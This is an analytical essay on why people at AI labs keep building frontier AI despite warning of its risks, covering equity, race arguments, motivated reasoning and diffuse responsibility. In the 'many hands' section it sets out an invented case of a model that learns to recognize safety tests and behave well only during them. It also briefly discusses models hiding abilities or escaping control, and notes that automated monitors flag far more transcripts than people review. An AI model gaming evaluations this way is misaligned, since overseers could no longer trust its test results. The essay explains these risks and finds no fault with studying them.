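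More information is available about money, mostly from Anthropic. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reported a monthly cost of over $100,000 per employee. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Recent hires presumably have much less, since *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put at least 400 early employees at $100 million or more.

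Suppose an employee with $40 million in shares is deciding whether to argue for a delay that would cut the share price by 5%. Winning the argument would cost that employee $2 million. A disaster could make the shares worthless, so shareholders have a reason to avoid one, but, like the company, they can lose only what they have. Safety researchers hold shares too, so equity doesn't necessarily favor capability work over safety work within a company, but it gives everyone who holds it, including the people whose job is to object, a financial reason not to slow down.

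Wealth can also make people more independent. An employee who can sell $40 million in shares doesn't need the job. If money has kept worried people quiet, more of them should speak up after a listing, but it is too early to tell whether they will. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported before the listing that each had a $14 billion stake, which would leave each of them about $2.8 billion. The pledge may not weaken the incentive much, because someone who plans to give a fortune to good causes still has a reason to want it to grow.

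Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. Fore reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that Amodei has worried about AI workers putting money before the mission. Candidates can probably guess which answer the company wants. There is no good public comparison of pay or promotion for capability and safety researchers at the same lab, so the claim that careers favor capability work rests largely on plausibility.

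Money is probably not the whole explanation either. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by some of the labs' harshest critics, describes a hypothetical engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but that quitting would hardly change the odds. Staying brings a large salary, respect and perhaps a place on the winning team. Even these critics think explanations of this kind are somewhat overdone.

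### Do markets punish unsafe AI?

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products that harm them. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that competition can favor well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks. It thinks this understanding is growing as outside researchers publish tests and laws such as California's SB 53 require labs to disclose safety information.

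This could change the result of the two-lab race. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who skip precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts their product. If a hurried lab in the example could lose the prize this way, a lab with a careful rival would do best to be careful too, provided customers had at least a 26% chance of finding out. At about 55%, care would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

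The chance of being found out may well be that high for faulty code and invented facts. The customer suffers the harm, often notices it within days and can switch to another supplier. But Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or that fall on third parties. If a customer uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, he gets what he wanted and someone else is harmed. The same is true if he uses it to commit fraud or to help make a biological weapon. Testing for such harms delays a release, and the company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor in the meantime.

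Even research on market incentives can leave out the harm that accidents cause. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) defines market welfare as consumers' utility plus the industry's profits. This measure doesn't directly account for harm to consumers from accidents, as the paper notes, so a market could score well on it while people were getting hurt.

Loss of control is the hardest case for the argument. A model that would escape human control might be just as pleasant to use as one that wouldn't, so customers would have no reason to prefer the safer one until it was too late to switch. Companies could instead learn from a competitor's mistake. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms sometimes hold back a product to see how a rival's turns out, although the advantage of being first to market can push them to release too early. Waiting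 only helps if the other firms and their customers survive the failure.

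## Why do people who call the risk grave build the technology anyway?

Unlike the pioneers, many of the people running frontier labs have talked about the danger. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If Anyone Builds It collects several similar remarks. Asked for the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Shane Legg said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Elon Musk called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company.

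Altman also signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, as did Hassabis, Legg and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized it, and the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. The statement called for making the risk a global priority but not for stopping or slowing development, so signatories who kept building AI didn't break a promise.

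By 2026 the warnings were more urgent. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman saying that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Amodei spoke at the same Security Council meeting in September. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

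Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the cynical view that such warnings are advertising, because the leaders were saying the same things before they had companies to advertise. He also cites Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. In the results, which have now been published, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A worry so common among people with nothing to sell is hard to dismiss as only a sales pitch. This doesn't prove that every executive is sincere, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some founders in 2015 had learned that talk of the end of the world could attract money.

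Even if the leaders mean what they say, they could still be neglecting the danger if their reasons for going on are bad enough.

### "It will be built anyway"

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He gave the practical conclusion in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Musk said in 2025 that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The full argument goes like this:

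- If this lab stopped, others would build equally powerful AI at about the same time.
- This lab would build it more carefully than they would.
- The lab doesn't speed up the race so much that it cancels out the benefit of its care.
- So the lab should keep building and try to stay ahead.

The argument depends on a premise people seldom mention, that a careful lab won't speed up the race too much by joining it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful lab that enters the race and wins half the time lowers the overall chance to 15%. But a strong new competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds five percentage points to both figures, the overall chance is back at 20%, and if it adds more, the careful lab has raised the risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

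The premise that one's own lab is more careful than its rivals is easier to fault. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be the most careful, so the rest are racing on a false premise. Outsiders could help identify the most careful lab by comparing the labs' incidents and what each lab does when a precaution would mean giving up a release.

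A lab can't easily learn whether others would carry on without it, because it would have to stop to find out. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a test. One lab announces that it has stopped capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. The lab would lose some of its lead but would learn whether its main excuse for racing is true. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

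The argument also depends on what the careful lab does with its lead. The blogger Scott Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to, but he thinks this probably won't happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and spend the remaining time making one system safe. They would release it just before the others catch up.

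This plan needs a lead long enough to do the research in. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. Vitalik makes the more basic objection that anyone who believes they are the good side can adopt the same plan. He thinks that in practice it amounts to an openly nationalist demand that America build transformative AI first.

Alexander answered with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he wouldn't want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government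 should reward the citizens.

The two writers seem to have different dangers in mind. A country's nuclear weapons can protect it without being used, so disarmament is a reasonable comparison if the worry is that a hostile state will use AI against its enemies, but a poor one if the worry is that nobody can control the AI. An uncontrollable AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so a careful lab that builds it first only makes the danger arrive sooner. Bengio rejects the race argument for roughly this reason, since he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

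*If Anyone Builds It* adds that engineers now mention China when asked why they do this work, though OpenAI's founders gave other reasons at the start. This change may be evidence about their motives, but a reason can be sound even if someone adopted it late, and the competition has become much stronger since 2015.

### "Safety research needs frontier models"

Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and methods that control weak systems may fail on strong ones. If only the companies that build frontier models can study them properly, and if this research reduces the risk more than building the models increases it, people who want to prevent a disaster should help build them, or at least work for a company that does.

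The point about access is a good one. Bengio concedes that lab employees have vastly more information and resources than the public. But it is an argument for access to frontier models, and building them is only one way to get that access. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to METR, an independent group that evaluates companies' systems. If such groups can do the work with access that labs grant them, safety researchers don't need to work for the labs. If the labs refuse to grant that access, they are causing the shortage they cite as a reason to build.

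Bengio's own project is a more direct test of the argument. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a podcast summary, critics think his design may arrive too late to matter because the frontier is moving so fast and costs so much to match. That outcome would lend some support to the labs' claim that safety has to come from whoever is in front, while a competitive system from LawZero would be strong evidence against that claim.

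Safety research at the labs could also add to the danger. In 2024 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that techniques for controlling a model also make it easier to sell. Ellen added that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas, and that a respected safety team helps a company recruit idealists and lobby politicians. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that listed jobs at the labs, disagreed. It thought working at a lab could be the best next step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety, though it urged them to take enormous care.

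All of these effects are plausible, but nobody has measured their relative strength. They also depend on the person's job. It would be odd to defend training a larger model by saying that a colleague needs it for safety research, unless the findings determine whether the company releases the model.

### "The benefits justify the risk"

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a personal reason for urgency, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But these hopes justify building AI now only if people can't get the benefits safely by waiting, and if the builders are entitled to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

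A rough calculation shows how much the point about waiting matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. The delay is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by at least:

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00375

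Even a 0.4 percentage point cut in the risk would justify a year's delay. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that is about one twenty-fifth of it. This calculation leaves out people born later, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. So enormous benefits are a good reason to build AI eventually, but a weak reason to hurry. The main defense of hurrying is that a delay would achieve nothing because less careful rivals would catch up, which depends on the claim that AI will be built anyway.

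Amodei has moved some way toward this conclusion. In his September essay, he says that labs must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. That is a fair reply to fatalists, but a risk that people can change may still be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

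The labs have a harder time showing that they are entitled to impose this risk on everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe is at least ten thousand times as high. He could reply that AI could offer benefits a bridge can't, such as curing cancer, but people can refuse to cross a bridge they don't trust, while nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. If Altman meant what he told the Security Council, that the risk is unacceptable at any level, he can't use the benefits to justify it.

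### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Bengio addressed his letter of October 8, 2026 to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that he wasn't judging anyone who stayed at the frontier companies, but he concluded that people who truly put safety first should leave, because safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic the month before and described a mood there close to resignation. According to Coxon, his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening, so they concentrated on trying to make their own part of it safe.

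Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues for staying, at least in a safety job. If a worried person turns the job down, an equally talented engineer who doesn't care about extinction will take it and work on whatever helps ship the current model. An insider also has more influence, and attracts more attention by resigning than an outsider does by never applying. Halberstadt advises people to publish their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account.

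One reader replied that if equally good replacements are waiting, worried people can safely leave the job to them and go to an organization like METR, which is short of talent. Halberstadt also conceded that the same reasoning seems to justify working on capabilities, and had no clear-cut answer. This is a serious weakness, because an argument that permits almost any job at a lab doesn't help anyone decide which jobs to refuse.

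Alexander objects to mass resignation because, if everyone who takes the danger seriously quits and governments never agree on a pause, the people left to build superintelligence will be the ones who care least. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that resigning in public plainly works as a way of raising the alarm, and that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

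People who know the arguments well have made opposite choices. About nine months before Benton left, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on the risks of transformative AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design its model's character. He explains the move at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Bengio's advice seems most persuasive for people who make models more capable. How persuasive it is for a safety researcher depends on whether the company would change its plans after hearing bad news from them, which an employee can judge better than Bengio can.

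### Does a stake in the work shape belief?

Bengio says in his letter that he fell into motivated reasoning so he could keep doing work he loved. Psychologists and economists have shown that people can reason this way without being dishonest.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit, based on a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same file and privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. When students knew which side they were on before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Since the file was the same, knowing their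 side first must have changed how the students read it. Later work by the same group found that warning people about the bias didn't help, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

People can also underestimate a technology's risks because they feel good about it, even if they have no personal stake in it. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, gave students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low. Students who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to rate it as less risky, though the text didn't mention risk. Time pressure made people more likely to treat high benefit as a sign of low risk. The researchers concluded that people base both judgments on their general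 feeling about a technology. An engineer who is thrilled by what AI could do for medicine might underestimate its dangers in the same way. However, many AI scientists rate both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, so the effect can't be overwhelming among them.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, compared the views of 170 toxicologists on chemicals with those of 262 members of the public. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those at universities or in government. Slovic and colleagues later found a similar difference among toxicologists in Britain. These were surveys, so they can't show whether the job shaped the opinion or people who trusted chemicals were happier to work for a chemical company.

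None of these studies tested AI researchers, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The closest evidence comes from interviews in which Field and colleagues found that lab staff were more worried than academics, the reverse of the pattern among toxicologists. This suggests that a stake in AI doesn't usually make people deny the danger.

An engineer at an AI lab can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and keep a clear conscience by also believing that things would be worse if somebody else did the job. If motivated reasoning is at work in the labs, it is more likely to be found in this belief than in denial of the danger. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online essay, accuses some people of wanting status, persuading themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely, and passing this view on to sincere colleagues. The essay has no data to support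 this. Researchers could collect some by asking job applicants whether a lab's work makes the world safer, then asking again two years later and comparing the people the lab hired with those it narrowly rejected.

### What happened when the rival disappeared

The Manhattan Project is a useful case because its original justification disappeared before the work was finished. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944, the head of the British team at Los Alamos told him that the Germans had given up on building one. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered the following May.

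In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right before they argued about how to use the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide. Rotblat was describing other people's motives forty years later, and the argument about Japan was a serious one that many presumably believed. Even so, hardly anyone left the project once the race that had prompted it was over.

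Rotblat's departure had little effect on his colleagues, partly because they didn't know why he had left. He had agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Today, people who want AI lab staff to leave usually want them to explain why in public.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, described the same attitude at his 1954 security clearance hearing. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after your technical success. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. People at least have time for that argument between testing a bomb and using it, but they might not if a machine could escape control during testing.

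Hinton used to borrow a phrase from Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. In 2015, in a conversation reported by the *New Yorker*, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is unusually good evidence because he said it against his own interest and while he was still doing the research. It also shows that someone can continue such work for reasons that have little to do with money.

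Geoffrey Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in 2023 the new language models convinced him that they were closer. He had also assumed that the brain learned better than any computer. He came to suspect the opposite, partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which brains can't do. He left Google so that he could speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The labs' leaders use much the same reasoning to justify building the technology. By October 2026, Hinton was campaigning for international regulation (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

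### What a motive can and can't show

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. Amodei could hold billions of dollars in Anthropic shares and still be right that authoritarian governments would build powerful AI without him. Readers can check his claim by looking at what those governments are doing.

Motives matter more when people have to take somebody's word. A company that says "We would be more careful than our rivals" is largely judging itself, using evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Babcock's students misjudged a case even though they had read the complete file and had little at stake, so it would be surprising if founders judged their own caution impartially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about remedies. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares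 to the public. That is a good reason to check whether the rules he wants would protect its lead, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

Critics of the labs have stakes too. In his letter, Bengio urges people to leave the labs and says that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you". Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, *If Anyone Builds It*, and have predicted disaster for so long that being wrong would be humiliating. Outside defenders of the race may also have stakes. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), which argues that careful companies need a lead to take precautions, was sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring. The sums are much larger at the labs, but people can be as attached to a reputation as to money.

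It would be reasonable to ask both sides to try the remedy that worked on Babcock's students. A lab that says it must stay in front could state how short its lead would have to become before racing stopped making sense. Bengio could say what a safety team inside a lab would have to achieve for him to advise its members to stay.

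## Why does risk come to look like someone else's job?

The labs' leaders justify carrying on with arguments about whether to build AI at all, but most employees never make that decision. They clean data, speed up training code or write tests. An engineer could believe that AI is dangerous and still see little connection between the danger and the day's work.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

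### How modular software divides responsibility

Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems out of modules, pieces of software that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Someone who adds a map to a website has to know how to request the map, but not how the mapping company draws it. Modularity lets many people work on one system at once and lets a programmer repair one part without understanding the rest. The evidence for these benefits is mixed, since errors tend to occur where modules meet, but nobody could build very large systems without dividing them up somehow.

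AI development is often split among people who work separately. Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. It might begin as an academic paper, become a free model that anyone can download, and reach the plant through a contractor who adapts it to the equipment there. The researcher who wrote the paper has probably never heard of the plant.

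To judge whether a system might do harm, a person needs to know where its data came from and how people will use it. Systems are built in modules so that nobody has to know all this. Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that dividing up the knowledge also weakens people's sense of responsibility, because they find it hard to feel responsible for a question they can't answer.

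### Where engineers place the harm

People at the start of the chain make tools so general that no particular harm seems connected to them. One university researcher had developed a procedure for optimizing machine learning models. When the interviewer asked if any use of it would worry him, he could think only of ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another interviewee compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes. If a customer turned the pipes into gun barrels, he didn't see how he could have stopped it, because he hadn't made the gun.

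One engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts because other people had written them. He also didn't check the translations for bias, because people judge a demonstration by its speed and accuracy, and he expected the next engineer to know what bias was. He thought the client who deployed the system had final responsibility.

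The client's engineers may not accept responsibility for the risks. At a company that made virtual-reality software for the defense industry, a technical lead said program managers acted as a "buffer" between him and the users, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. The company was trying to keep him out of all conversations with customers, and he thought it should.

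To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be describing how the work is organized rather than making excuses, and to a large extent he was. Participants could also see the harm clearly when they stopped speaking as engineers. One, who worked on a general-purpose AI framework, found it hard when people outside work asked if he was helping drones to kill people. He felt he couldn't deny it, since the military does use AI for that.

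Employers often made it easier not to think about harm. One participant had no time in his week for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a short document describing a model's limits and intended uses. Another participant knew who all his clients were, but he expected to lose track of them once the company had 10,000.

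Companies also pass responsibility to others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, responded to a discrimination lawsuit by arguing that it only supplied the tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. When Air Canada's chatbot misled customers, the paper reports, the airline went further and claimed that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", even though a chatbot can't pay compensation.

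Outside experts assign most of the responsibility to the start of the chain, where engineers in the interviews felt it least. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible various groups were for addressing 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk.

The engineers' view is more reasonable for some harms than for others. A hospital knows things about its patients that the maker of a general model can't, so it makes sense for the hospital to check how the model treats them. But if a model has learned to pursue the wrong goal, the fault is inside the module, and customers can't be expected to find it because they bought the module to avoid having to look inside.

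### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible for it. This is the problem of many hands, and it can arise inside a single company even if everybody does their job well. Suppose that five teams build a model (the example is invented):

- The data team gathers text from the web and removes private information, as its instructions require. Some of the remaining text describes common safety tests for AI.
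- The pretraining team trains the model on this text and reaches its target for accuracy.
- The team in charge of later training rewards the model for completing tasks, and for behaving well in situations that happen to resemble the tests.
- The evaluation team runs the tests and correctly reports that the model passed.
- The release team confirms that the model passed every required test, and ships it.

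The model may have learned to recognize tests and to behave well only during them. To suspect this, someone would have to know what was in the data, what the later training rewarded and what the tests looked like, but a different team knows each of these things. If the model later does harm, all five teams can show that they did what the company asked. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it structural secrecy when the way an organization is divided hides a danger that nobody is trying to hide.

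AI makes the problem worse because its failures are hard to trace. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed interviews with 27 AI professionals. One explained that an engineer can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code but usually can't do this with an AI model. Another thought developers could shift blame, as Boeing does when it blames a supplier, by saying "I am just using someone else's component." In the interviews by Anthis and colleagues, a participant described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody understanding the whole process. When these professionals discussed who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often blamed the data, which can't be held responsible and may have been collected by people at another company.

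AI systems are doing a growing share of the work, including some of the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity each week, which is one or two in every thousand transcripts. People review about 50 of those flagged, or one in 2,000. So an engineer may assume that another person will check the work when no person will.

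Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, so the arrangement has to change. A lab could start by naming one person to answer for the whole model. But Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "nominal responsibility", where the person named has no power to intervene. A lab could easily create a post like that by accident.

### Which harms engineers learn to count

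For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people on three healthcare projects in Finland. The developers accepted responsibility for writing error-free code and keeping sensitive data secure, and they had established ways of doing both. They were much less concerned about what their systems might do to people, and they considered only physical harm relevant.

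One of the projects was a statistical tool for detecting social marginalization. Its data analyst recognized that a mistake might misdirect public money or lead a school to do something useless, but said "no one is going to die because of it". Another team was building a speech tool that might affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the tool didn't make the formal diagnosis.

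Three prototypes are a small sample, but counting only physical harm would be a bad habit to bring to a frontier lab. A language model can't physically harm anyone directly, and most of the ways it might contribute to a catastrophe involve an intermediary, such as a person who follows its advice or a computer it breaks into. An engineer who looks only for direct physical harm could therefore conclude that a model poses no catastrophic risk without having considered these indirect routes.

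Developers may also define safety as whatever can go wrong in their own part of the system. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked people who build AI into software an open question about "AI safety", and they interpreted it in terms of specific technical failures in their own work. This view is useful because engineers can do something about a specific failure, but it won't reveal a danger like the one in the five-team example, where every part works.

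The view that risk is someone else's job may start partly at college. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech reported on a study of 326 engineering students at four American colleges. The surveys began in 2003, according to eCampus News (2014), and the last round, 18 months after graduation, covered those who had taken engineering jobs. Cech measured how important the students considered professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social concerns such as helping others in need. Their ratings of all four fell significantly after the first year.

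In an NSPE interview, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech blamed the culture of engineering rather than coldhearted engineers. In Cech's account, students learn that social and political questions can and should be kept out of technical work, and that technical skills matter more than social ones. This is much like modularity, with society as a module whose inner workings an engineer doesn't need to know.

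The result is less clear than it sounds. For three of the four measures, Cech asked students what makes a successful *career*, so some may have cared as much as ever but learned what employers reward. The measure of social concerns avoids this problem, because Cech asked what mattered to the students personally, and it fell too. But the study had no comparison group of students in other subjects, and a page from UMBC, a university in Maryland, quotes Cech acknowledging that young adults may just become more cynical in general. In addition, more than half the sample attended one university, MIT.

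Teaching may counteract the decline. Cech found that students in programs that put more emphasis on ethical and social issues later expressed more concern on all four measures. *Learning to prioritize the public good*, based on a representative survey of working US engineers, found that those who had learned about their duties to the public in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on a concern. Nearly a third of the engineers surveyed said they had never had such training. Neither result proves that the teaching caused the difference, since people who already care about the public may be more likely to choose these programs or to remember the classes.

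### The safety-team paradox

Nearly all of these studies concern ordinary AI products or engineering in general. No published study seems to have repeated Widder and Nafus's interviews inside a frontier lab, so applying their findings to one involves some guesswork. A frontier lab does more of the work itself, which leaves it fewer other companies to blame. Its staff also talk about catastrophe far more than the developers of a translation demo do. It usually has people whose whole job is safety, which could lessen the problem or make it worse.

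The case for having specialists is strong. Even conscientious engineers mostly wouldn't be much good at safety work without training. Widder and Nafus describe a student who was building software to detect cancer and knew that he didn't understand how the X-ray machine had produced his images, which an ethics checklist wouldn't have taught him. It is probably at least as hard to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities or could help someone make a biological weapon. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in saying so, but people who spend all day looking for risks probably do find them sooner.

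Once a company has a safety team, everyone else may stop thinking about safety. The closest thing to direct evidence is another study by Vakkuri's group, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), which covered six people at five companies. All six said that ethics was useful to their organization but that their development practices took no account of it. One of them, who led development at a medical AI company, explained that the developers there thought about ethics "even less" because strict regulation had already settled many ethical questions.

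That may be good for patients, because a developer who follows sound rules without thinking can make a safer product than a thoughtful one without rules. But regulators have had decades to learn how medical products fail, and nobody has comparable experience with AI that surpasses people. A safety team at a frontier lab is therefore more likely to miss something, so it matters more whether other people are still looking for risks.

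A simple calculation shows how much they would have to stop looking before the team did more harm than good. Suppose that each of a lab's five other teams has a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Now the lab adds a safety team with a 60% chance of noticing the flaw. If the other teams stay as alert as before, the overall chance rises to 87%. If they stop looking, it falls to 60%, which is worse than having no safety team. On these invented figures, the safety team is worth having unless each of the other teams becomes about five times less likely to notice the flaw, leaving it with about a 4% chance. The calculation makes the lab look slightly safer than it would be, because teams that share the same assumptions tend to miss the same flaws, and because noticing a flaw doesn't fix it.

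People outside the safety teams still seem to think about risk. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and the lab staff in Field and colleagues' interviews regularly discussed the dangers of automating AI research. However, someone can sign a statement about AI in general and still assume that the safety team has checked their own model. Neither source shows what engineers do when they have a safety question about their own work.

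The labs' published policies give little sign that they expect ordinary engineers to look for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded what 12 companies had written about managing severe risks, and eight of them, including Google DeepMind, scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic scored 50%. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. It wrote that it would make risk part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, and would interview engineering teams about early warning signs. The grades are based only on documents, so a company may be more careful than its score suggests if it never wrote its practices down, or less careful if its engineers haven't read the policy.

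Another way to avoid the paradox is to put safety and research under the same manager. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that OpenAI would replace the head of safety role with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. This could make safety part of every research decision, but the person who hears the safety team's objections could also be responsible for delivering the next model.

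### Responsibility for working relations

Widder and Nafus recommend what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called located accountability. Suchman thought of building technology as "entry into the networks of working relations". On this view, engineers are responsible for their actual working relations with the people whose work they depend on and the people who will depend on theirs. This asks more of engineers than answering only for their own module, which is not enough, but it doesn't make the unreasonable demand that every engineer foresee everything that might come of their work.

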